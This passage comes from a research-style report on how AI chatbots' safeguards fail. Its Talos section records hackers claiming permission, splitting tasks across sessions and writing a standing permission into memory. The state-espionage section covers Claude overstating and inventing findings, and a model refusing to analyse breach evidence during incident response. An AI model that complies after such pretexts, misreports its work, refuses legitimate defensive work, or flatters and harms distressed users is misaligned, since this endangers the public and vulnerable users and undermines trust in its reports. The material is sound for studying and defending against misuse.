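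The testers deliberately put warning signs into the conversations. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the prompts contained racist language and other signs of extremist views, which the chatbots could have taken into account. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently tried to discourage the user, which it did in 76 per cent of its responses.

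These failures differ from the ones GAO found. When a person disguises a request, the assistant may have no evidence that it is dangerous. The CCDH and CNN testers supplied that evidence, and most of the chatbots either failed to connect it with the request or helped anyway.

The two tests also set different standards for help. CCDH and CNN counted individual responses, and a response could count as help even if it was far from a complete plan. GAO assessed whether all the information from one product combined was enough to plan and carry out an attack, and asked experts to check it. Perplexity's 100 per cent in the CCDH and CNN test therefore doesn't mean that its answers would have met GAO's standard every time. But far more people could do what the CCDH and CNN testers did, including an angry, impatient teenager who knows nothing about jailbreaks.

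Claude did best in the first test but was still one of the four products that gave GAO usable information a few months later. The two results don't contradict each other, because the requests were different and the versions may have been too. A product can be good at refusing people who make their intentions obvious and still help someone who conceals them and keeps trying. The CCDH and CNN results are more relevant to a parent choosing an assistant for a teenager, while GAO's are more relevant to an official worried about organised attackers.

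### What does the help add?

Much of the information in GAO's test was already public. In the conclusions that CBS News quotes, the agency wrote that the details were "not novel" and that many of them were available on the internet. An assistant that repeats what a library or a search engine would provide has broken its developer's rules, but it hasn't necessarily made anyone more dangerous. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift by comparing people who have the assistant with people who have only the other means. If *p*ₐ is the share of people who complete a task with an assistant and the internet, and *p*ᵢ is the share who complete it with the internet alone, then

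uplift = *p*ₐ − *p*ᵢ

Some studies report the ratio *p*ₐ / *p*ᵢ instead. Either way, the comparison is fair only if participants are randomly assigned to get the assistant or not, because people who choose to use one may already be more skilled or more motivated.

GAO's test, run by investigators who were not beginners, provides some evidence about *p*ₐ but none about *p*ᵢ. Anthropic criticized the test for this in its reply, saying that the agency had no baseline without a model and so could not measure uplift. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK.

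That answer is in tension with one of the agency's most quoted statements. GAO says in its summary that the assistants turned existing information into viable plans within hours, when the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The figure of hours comes from GAO's test, but the comparison with weeks or months is an estimate. The estimate is believable, because language models are best at finding, selecting and organising text, and GAO adds that the assistants could suggest ideas that basic research would not easily turn up. GAO could have tested the estimate by giving the same two scenarios to investigators with a search engine and no assistant, then asking the same experts to judge both sets of plans without knowing which was which.

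Saving time could matter even when the information is public. A person who would lose interest after a week of difficult reading may stay interested through an evening of conversation. Faster preparation may also leave family, friends or police less time to notice. But an assistant speeds up only the reading and planning. Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the shop for its user, and practical work of that kind takes as long as before.

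Hassan concluded from the test that the threat to public safety "is no longer theoretical". GAO's results partly support her, because determined investigators got the information despite the safeguards on four leading products. But the results don't show how many more people could carry out an attack as a result.

### What randomised studies have found

The most direct evidence on whether AI assistants give practical help comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out real laboratory tasks, modelled on work with viruses, using either AI assistants and the internet or the internet alone. Among those with assistants, 5.2 per cent completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet.

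The assistant group did slightly worse, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the assistants. The percentages correspond to about four of the 77 people in the assistant group and five of the 76 in the internet group, so one more success in the assistant group would have made the rates nearly equal. The usual approximate formula for a 95 per cent margin of error puts the true difference anywhere between about 9 points in favour of the internet group and 6 points in favour of the assistant group. A 6-point advantage would mean that assistants nearly doubled the completion rate. The study would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

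The trial's more detailed results, however, slightly favor the assistant group. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that assistants raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A factor below 1 would mean that assistants lowered the chance of success, so the data are consistent with a small decrease, no effect or a substantial increase. The study is good evidence that mid-2025 assistants did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller effect, which could still matter when the possible harm is very large.

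The study also can't show how much newer assistants would help. Its participants used models from mid-2025, which developers have replaced several times since. A better model might help more by explaining a failed step more accurately, or it might make little difference because a beginner still has to carry out the step by hand.

The results are very different for tasks that people do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study led by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models did better than experts who had only the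 internet. Almost nine in ten participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information out of the models, despite the safeguards.

The two studies are consistent if chatbots help mostly with knowledge and analysis, and much less with hands-on work. Someone can answer a question about a laboratory method correctly and still ruin the sample. A question-based test would then overstate the danger from a beginner who has to do the practical work, but it might be about right for someone who already has the practical skill and lacks some of the theory.

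GAO's scenarios include both kinds of work. Collecting public information and arranging it into a plan resembles the computer-based tasks, where the measured uplift is large. Building a device that works is closer to the laboratory trial. The figures don't apply directly, because biology differs from the subjects GAO chose, but they are a reason to give GAO's estimate of time saved more weight for planning than for building.

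### Are jailbroken answers less accurate?

The methods used to get past a safeguard can make the answer worse. A person may have to use a fictional setting, substitute terms for key details or spread the request over many messages. As a result, the model may give inaccurate information to stay in character, or misunderstand what the person wants to know.

Checking this with dangerous questions is difficult, because someone would have to establish which dangerous answers were correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a way around the problem in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, for which the right answers are known, and then used eight jailbreak methods to make the models answer anyway. They could then compare accuracy before and after. If *a*₀ is the model's accuracy without the added refusals and *a*ⱼ its accuracy under a jailbreak,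 the tax is the share of accuracy lost:

(*a*₀ − *a*ⱼ) / *a*₀

A model that got 90 per cent of the problems right originally and 45 per cent under a jailbreak would have lost half its accuracy, a tax of 50 per cent. The largest loss the researchers found was 92 per cent, even though the jailbreak had succeeded in getting the model to answer. A test that counts only whether the model answered would have recorded that case as a complete failure of the safeguard, although the attacker had obtained very little.

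Relying on this loss as a protection would be unwise. In mathematics, one wrong step spoils everything after it, whereas a model may recall a fact correctly even in the middle of a strange fiction. The experiments also used older models with artificial refusals, which may behave differently from refusals produced by the safety training in a current product. The size of the loss also depends on the jailbreak method. Gradual escalation often ends with a plainly worded question, so it may distort the answer less than a method that hides the meaning of every word.

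The GAO test is a rough check on finished products. Its investigators got past the safeguards of two assistants in the explosives scenario, and the experts they consulted judged the technical information sound. Any loss of accuracy was too small to make those answers useless. GAO had nothing to compare the answers with, so the test can't show whether the same products would have been more accurate without their safeguards.

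An expert can correct or discard a flawed answer, but also needs the assistant less. A beginner may follow the same answer until it fails and have no idea why. If jailbroken answers are often wrong but look right, the errors mainly hinder novices, the group that assistants would otherwise help most.

### Why follow-up questions may matter more than the first answer

An assistant can help when something goes wrong, while a web page gives everyone the same instructions. Suppose someone follows an assistant's bread recipe and ends up with a dense, flat loaf. The recipe doesn't mention that mistake, but the assistant can ask how long the dough rose and how warm the kitchen was, suggest the most likely cause and say what to change. The recipe contained little that a cookbook wouldn't, whereas a diagnosis of this person's error is much harder to find by searching.

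The effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has *m* steps, each of which goes right with probability *q*, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance of finishing is *q*ᵐ. If the person can describe each failure to an assistant and recovers from it with probability *c*, the chance of finishing becomes

[*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*]ᵐ

If a task has ten steps and a person working without help has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one, they finish the task 10.7 per cent of the time. An assistant that helps them recover from half of their mistakes raises the chance of success at each step to 90 per cent and the chance of finishing to 34.9 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real steps differ in difficulty, but modest help with individual mistakes can add up over a long task.

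The same calculation applies to inaccurate jailbroken answers. Suppose the inaccuracy lowers the chance of success at each step from 80 to 60 per cent. The chance of completing all ten steps falls from 10.7 to 0.6 per cent, which would make the jailbreak almost worthless. If follow-up questions let the person recover from half of the failures, the chance of success returns to 80 per cent for each step and 10.7 per cent for the whole task. A test that scores one jailbroken answer for accuracy would not measure this recovery.

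Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason for caution, because its participants could ask follow-up questions throughout and still did not finish more often. In the formula's terms, *c* may have been small. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which observations matter and describe them accurately, and the assistant has to interpret the description without seeing the bench. Zhang's computer-based study suggests the same weakness, because the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best help the models could give.

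As models improve, users may find it easier to give an assistant the information it needs. A more capable assistant can ask better questions, and a user who can send a photograph no longer has to know which details to describe. Any such gain would help a student in a teaching laboratory as much as someone with bad intentions.

Safeguards may still prevent harm after a chatbot has given a harmful first answer. Someone who depends on the chatbot's corrections has to come back, perhaps many times over several days, and each return is another chance to detect the project and stop helping. But a request to explain why the third step failed looks like ordinary troubleshooting unless the safeguard also has a record of what that step was.

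## Who gets past safeguards in practice, and for what?

Criminal hackers, fraudsters, state-linked spies and members of armed groups have all obtained forbidden help from AI assistants. The hackers whose chats researchers have read usually only had to say that they had permission. The evidence comes from prompt logs that attackers left on computers, accounts that AI companies investigated, and interviews with former fighters. Unlike the tests by Cisco and GAO, this evidence shows what people wanted and what they did after the first answer. Many of these people used long conversations mainly to get work done and spent little effort wearing down refusals.

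### What hackers' own chat logs contain

The largest set of such chats comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026 by Talos, Cisco's threat research group. AI coding tools save the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos found its records after hackers exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The machines ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, which can write programs and run commands as well as answer questions. Talos calls the collection "a significant corpus" but doesn't say how many logs it holds. It gives session counts for only three cases (five, 64 and two).

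The users had the models write malicious software, run criminal operations on a larger scale, and look for security flaws. To get past the safeguards, most claimed to own the equipment or to be taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Talos found no elaborate encoding. Some users split the risky work across several sessions, and one wrote a general permission into the assistant's memory so that it applied to every later conversation.

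| Operator | Justification or method | Model's reaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool that floods websites with traffic | Testing protection for a home network | Built the tool, then resisted requests for changes | Basic tool delivered |
| Bulk mailer | The addresses belonged to former members of the operator's own site | Objected, then changed its assessment | Working platform with persistent faults |
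| Spanish-speaking group or person attacking cryptocurrency apps | Gave the model the role of a criminal hacker | Refused | Switched to an unrestricted model and copied data on over 1,300 users |
| Brazilian security tester | "It's my own site" | Refused some attacks and carried out others | About 1.9 million password guesses, none successful |
| Chinese-speaking operator | A hacking competition | Complied | Obtained recordings from live cameras, but failed to take over a server |
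| Users of Hephaestus, an automated attack toolkit | Small tasks in neutral wording | Little or no resistance | Several break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia |

In the traffic-tool case, follow-up questions helped both the operator and the model. The operator understood little about programming and had to keep coming back when something didn't work. Those later messages made the purpose clear, and the model began to refuse. The operator already seemed to control almost 2,000 Android televisions, presumably without their owners' knowledge. The refusals made further improvements slow and tiresome, but the model had already supplied the basic tool.

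In the bulk-mail case, the safeguard failed even though the model had flagged the problem. It pointed out that the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the messages, and compared the plan to phishing. The operator replied that the site had once had about 50 million members. The model then treated the recipients as those members, although the names of the data files pointed to other companies' customers, and it suggested an innocent explanation for the names that the operator hadn't offered. A safeguard that reads the whole conversation would have had the same contradictory evidence, but would still have needed to give it more weight than the operator's latest claim.

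Talos doesn't report how many requests the models refused, so "usually" is its analysts' judgement, not a measured rate. The logs also come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful hackers may work differently. Some users may have been telling the truth when they said they had permission. Talos thinks one bug-bounty hunter, who used a model to prepare more than 40 findings, was probably legitimate. In the chats recovered from one criminal operation that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, the operator used AI to manage servers, but the chats don't directly connect the AI to the mining tools.

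Axios adds that some of the hackers appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from businesses. That weakens any check based on an account's history, because the history comes from a company with ordinary reasons to write and test software.

### Does it help beginners or experts?

The hackers Talos studied achieved very different things depending on their skill. Beginners could get a working tool, but they couldn't judge its faults or extend it. Experienced users built systems that found unknown flaws or ran attacks with little supervision. One French-speaking operator, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but better at running attacks, used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated tool for collecting passwords and other secrets. The target list had 9,180 internet addresses, and the files recovered came from 54 of them, about 0.6 per cent, but a low success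 rate is no great obstacle when the attempts are automated.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied posts on underground forums for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* and found little sign that chatbots had lowered the skill needed for cybercrime. Beginners got more from ready-made scripts, which had been circulating for years, while people who could already program used AI to check errors and replace their old reference sheets. The researchers also think the role of jailbroken models in teaching hacking is overstated. Newcomers to these forums want company and standing in a group as much as knowledge, and a chatbot can't connect them with other people.

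The two accounts agree on skill but differ on safeguards. Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection, whereas Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that they had some effect. Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime* puts the forum sample at 97,895 threads and reports that most jailbreaks soon stopped working. Part of the difference probably comes from who the researchers could observe. Forum threads include people who tried an assistant, met a refusal and gave up, while Talos's most detailed cases are of people who got some results. The forum study also doesn't cover tools released after it appeared in March 2026.

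There are already signs of more ambitious use. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) describes criminals using a previously unknown software flaw with an attack program that Google's threat researchers believe AI helped to develop. It is the first such case the researchers know of. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes a case closer to a multi-turn jailbreak in the strict sense. The company recovered conversations from the attackers' servers in which they repeatedly reworked their requests to Claude during a campaign against Mexican government bodies. The attackers collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data.

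A single answer might give a hacker a piece of code. In a continuing session, the model can also run the code, read the error message and try again, without the hacker needing to understand what went wrong. In the Chinese-speaking operator's two sessions, the model took more than 4,200 actions, most of them commands.

### State-linked groups

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

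The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software then divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of the model. A request to check whether a login works, for example, is routine in a real security test. The software kept track of the overall plan and passed on results, so the malicious purpose of the whole attack was not visible to any single instance. This method combines an adopted role with task-splitting across conversations. In Talos's logs, Hephaestus used the same arrangement with more than a dozen specialised agents.

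Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The operator therefore accounted for at most about 14 per cent of the working time in either example. But working time doesn't measure how much the human role mattered, since people chose the targets, approved the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, and decided which data to take.

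Claude's mistakes also slowed the group down. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic sees this as a remaining obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Account-level monitoring caught what the checks on individual tasks had missed, though only after some of the break-ins. The model could keep notes and resume a campaign days later, which made long conversations useful to the group but also left a long record of its activity. Anthropic doesn't name the victims, and outsiders can't reconstruct the 80 to 90 per cent figure from what it published. The company had reasons to publicise the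 case beyond warning others, since it presents the same abilities as an argument for using Claude in defence.

An operation can go ahead even when a model refuses to help. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert online campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort appeared to involve hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the group's own computers. An organisation of that size can do without any one company's assistant. Editing the reports was ordinary office work that needed no jailbreak, and OpenAI learned more about the operation from it than from the refused request.

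### Fraudsters

Fraud depends on conversation more than any other crime described here, because the victim has to keep replying. In a case OpenAI calls "Date Bait", a network very likely based in Cambodia ran a fake dating service aimed at young men in Indonesia. Paid social media ads led the men to an AI chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist, which passed them on to staff, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. After gaining a man's trust, the network asked him to complete a series of "tasks", each requiring a larger payment.

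The fraudsters had to keep writing answers that suited each man's last reply, in a language that many of the supervisors didn't speak. They also used ChatGPT to translate between the Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse accounts and write daily reports on how much more money they might extract from each target. Apart from their purpose, these are normal business tasks. OpenAI also mentions people who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

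OpenAI says the operation likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The fraudsters' messages suggest that they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI says it can't verify these claims, and the fraudsters may have exaggerated to impress their supervisors. OpenAI also thinks the targeted advertisements did much to attract victims, so it's unclear how much the model contributed to the operation's income.

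The description of the case doesn't include a jailbreak. A request to translate an affectionate message looks the same from a fraudster as from someone in a long-distance relationship, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to the person in the relationship. The daily reports on victims are much stronger evidence of fraud, but connecting them with the translations requires looking at the user's whole account, or at several accounts together.

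### The curious and people contemplating violence

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received detailed answers. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) links the rise in such questions to an upgrade to ChatGPT in summer 2025. Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026) says OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly.

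The figure counts people who asked, and it's unclear from the public accounts how many of them were serious, got usable instructions or had to work around a refusal. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, relays the Journal's caution that the users may have been testing the system's limits. Students, crime writers and people who enjoy provoking a chatbot can ask the same first question as a poisoner. Those who do it for fun seldom appear as a separate group in misuse reports, because nothing happens afterwards that anyone would investigate. They enjoy finding out where the limits are, and being refused is part of the fun.

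Later messages can distinguish the two groups, but sometimes too late. The Romanian summary mentions a user who asked about making a poison, received a detailed explanation and then reportedly spoke of killing his parents. A safeguard might have recognised the danger then, but the model had already answered. During a conversation, the model also adapts the information to what someone with violent intentions can follow. The Journal's report describes patient answers pitched at the level of a high-school student.

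OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, the company says it contacts law enforcement when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. The article also says that users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. US law generally doesn't require companies to report such users. A ban removes a person's access to one product, and the company can no longer see what they do next.

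Both main factions of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, used AI for weapons, planning, security and reviews after an operation. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, held 57 interviews with 27 former members and published the results in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they named. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the factions had set up dedicated units and organised training.

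According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Islamic State has reportedly offered lessons in jailbreaking since 2023 and trained Boko Haram commanders. Extremists elsewhere share methods less formally. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found supporters exchanging prompts and links to conversations and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to the German broadcaster DW. Because methods are shared, many people can use a jailbreak that they wouldn't have had the patience to find themselves.

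A continuing conversation differs most from a manual in reviews after an operation. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes groups using AI at every stage from preparation to review, so members could report what had happened and ask what to change. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich, quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

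These accounts rely on memory, and a former fighter may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what the group could do. Many of the 57 interviews were repeat conversations with the same 27 people, which helps a researcher check a story for consistency but doesn't add witnesses. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists last involved with the groups in 2024. Their accounts therefore concern models available in 2024 or earlier and can't show how well current safeguards would have held. Juelich wrote that users had got around "some safeguards", which leaves it unclear how much of the help required a jailbreak.

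Pearl is sceptical that the chatbot's help was worth having in one well-known example. Boko Haram members reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then practised and used them in an attack. Pearl points out that a good book on motocross would probably have helped too. Analysts and US officials quoted in the New York Times, as reproduced on the blog skybrian, also doubt that AI will transform terrorism overnight. The training and the dedicated units are stronger evidence that the help was useful, because an armed group has few skilled people to spare and would be unlikely to assign them to something useless.

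### Professionals whose work looks like an attack

Security testers try to break into systems with the owner's permission, and doctors and toxicologists ask about lethal doses. When an assistant refuses them, they may explain themselves, rephrase, or divide the job into smaller questions, just as an attacker does. A conversation lets them supply the context that their first message left out.

In some of Talos's logs, models asked for that context. When one user wanted to test a company's systems, the model asked for the address of a bug-bounty programme or a written agreement, one of which a genuine tester would normally have. In other conversations with the Brazilian operator, the model accepted a brief claim to own the site, even though it had demanded written authorisation before another attack. Such inconsistency mainly helps dishonest users, who can try again until the model accepts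 their claim.

Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models "have to actually support" people who do this work for a living. During a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company's main cloud-based model refused to analyse evidence of the attack, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. OpenAI executives also reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

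### How much misuse goes unseen?

None of these records can show how common successful misuse is. If *N* is the number of successful cases, *d* the share that a company detects and *r* the share of those that it publishes, then

published cases = *N* × *d* × *r*

If the company detects half of all successful cases and publishes four-fifths of those, 40 published cases mean there were 100 in total. If it detects one in 50 and publishes a fifth of those, the same 40 mean there were 10,000. Outsiders don't know either share, and the company can't know what share it detects. A rise in published cases may therefore reflect more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

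Companies also choose which cases to describe, and a state-sponsored campaign makes a more interesting report than many clumsy attempts that a filter stopped. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of Anthropic's investigations, so it depends less on one striking case. Malpedia, a reference site on malicious software, lists 37 group labels under the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. But broader reporting by one company still leaves out misuse the company didn't detect and anything the same people did on other companies' products. OpenAI says in its February report that such groups may use different models at different points in their work.

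The other sources each miss different people. Talos could read chats only from people who had made a mistake, forum researchers see only what members choose to post, and Juelich could interview only people who had survived and left. All of these methods found people using mainstream assistants for harmful work, and that finding is somewhat more credible because the methods are so different. They are much weaker evidence of which group does so most.

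A count of misuse cases would also overstate the number of multi-turn jailbreaks. The dating fraudsters' translations look like legitimate requests, and many of Talos's hackers got past the safeguards with a single sentence before a long working session. In the Mexican case, by contrast, the attackers kept revising their requests to overcome resistance. The Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade a restricted model, then switched to an unrestricted one that did the work without refusing. Someone who starts with an unrestricted model on their own computer never has to persuade it, and no AI company has the conversation to check for misuse.

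## What goes wrong in long conversations when nobody is attacking?

Safeguards can weaken over a long conversation even if the user isn't trying to get past them. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), a post about users in distress, that "these safeguards can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

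The people at risk here may be lonely, frightened or excited by an idea, and many start with homework or a practical question. The main warning sign is their state of mind, which the model has to infer from text that may be spread over weeks. Hackers and fraudsters who misuse assistants on purpose, by contrast, leave traces such as reworded requests and false claims of permission.

### Why safeguards can weaken

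Long conversations would produce more failures even if the safeguards stayed equally reliable throughout, because each reply is another chance to fail, just as each new try gives an attacker another chance to succeed. If one reply in a thousand is harmful and replies are independent, a conversation of ten replies has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a harmful reply, and a conversation of a thousand replies has a 63 per cent chance. OpenAI goes further and says that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows, which would make later replies more likely to be harmful. Its post includes no measurements of this and no explanation of the cause.

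A direct test would put the same worrying message after 10, 100 and 1,000 turns of otherwise harmless conversation and compare the replies. OpenAI has moved in that direction. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) mentions new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but gives no results.

One possible cause is that the accumulated text outweighs the safety training. Russinovich and Salem's test with sentences from the model's own earlier reply supports part of this idea, but those sentences came from a successful attack on an older model. Li and colleagues found that the arrangement of the text matters more than its length, so a long chat about gardening may not weaken the safety training. An ordinary conversation could accidentally end up arranged like an attack if someone keeps returning to a dark subject and each reply goes slightly further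 than the last. This is conjecture, because neither experiment tested ordinary conversations.

The model may also match the user's tone and beliefs. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users and flatter them sycophancy. OpenAI admits in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that an update earlier that year made the model "too agreeable", so it withdrew the update and changed how it used feedback from users. That episode shows that training can make a model too agreeable, but not that a model becomes more agreeable as a conversation gets longer. Agreement might grow through a loop in which the user states a belief, the model affirms it, the affirmation becomes part of the model's input, and the user replies with more confidence. But a model that was equally agreeable throughout could produce much the same transcript, with only the user's beliefs becoming more extreme. Telling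 the two apart would require an experiment that held the user's messages constant.

A role or story can also persist. If the assistant has written for weeks as a confidant, or as a partner in a great discovery, a reply outside that role fits poorly with the preceding text. Role-play helped the attackers in Cisco's tests, but it is still conjecture that a role nobody set up deliberately has the same effect. Memory could carry such a role into a new conversation, and the user can certainly do so by continuing the next morning from where they stopped.

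Some failures in long conversations have nothing to do with length. In the August post, OpenAI also says that its classifiers sometimes rated content as less severe than it was, so some content that the company meant to block got through. A classifier with that fault could miss dangerous content as easily in the first message as in a much later one.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August, the day the company published its post about long interactions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable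 care.

The complaint describes a gradual change over several months. It says Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. At first, the replies encouraged him to think positively. From January 2025, his parents allege, ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. They say it several times discouraged him from talking to his family, although it also repeatedly advised him to seek help.

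The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged Adam's messages many times and that nobody acted on the flags. According to Bloomberg Law, the complaint adds that OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If the allegations are true, the company could detect the danger but failed to act on it. No court has yet tested these allegations.

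OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its argument that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating back to several years before he first used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the filing as attributing the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said in the filing that he got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was inventing a character.

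The two accounts conflict on cause and responsibility, but less on what the transcript contains. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and also give harmful replies, and according to the complaint itself, ChatGPT did both. OpenAI's general description in August of a correct first response followed by a later failure would also fit such a transcript, but it doesn't mention the Raines and isn't an admission about their son's case.

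The misuse argument raises a question of design as well as law. Someone who invents a reason for a question has, in a narrow sense, used one of the methods attackers use. But a made-up character is a much weaker excuse if the same person has already said he is thinking of suicide, and a safeguard can take that into account only if it reads the earlier messages. The full transcripts might help show how much of that earlier text was in the model's input each time.

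Outsiders have seen only parts of those transcripts. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected portions that needed more context, and that the company gave the transcripts to the court under seal. A December update says the family had decided to keep only some of them sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on the rest.

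In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT, including this one, for joint handling. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August that judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers and warned them to avoid unnecessary disagreement and delay. In late 2026 the proceeding still appeared to be at this preparatory stage, with no ruling on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

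Some of the legal questions affect far more than one family. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that product liability law covers products, not services, and that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court accepts that description, the strict liability claims could fail regardless of what the transcripts contain. In a case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design. The courts also have to decide whether free-speech law protects a chatbot's replies.

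In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 new complaints filed on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Four came from individuals whose lawyers expect to join the California proceeding. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel and reach different conclusions.

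The alleged harm can also be physical. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer, allege that ChatGPT helped her stop a prescribed medicine over about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI had not yet answered in court, but it said that she had used a model it has since discontinued. It removed that model, GPT-4o, from the consumer app on 13 February 2026. The removal limits what these cases can show about ChatGPT today, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI is liable for what happened before.

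### Three weeks with Allan Brooks

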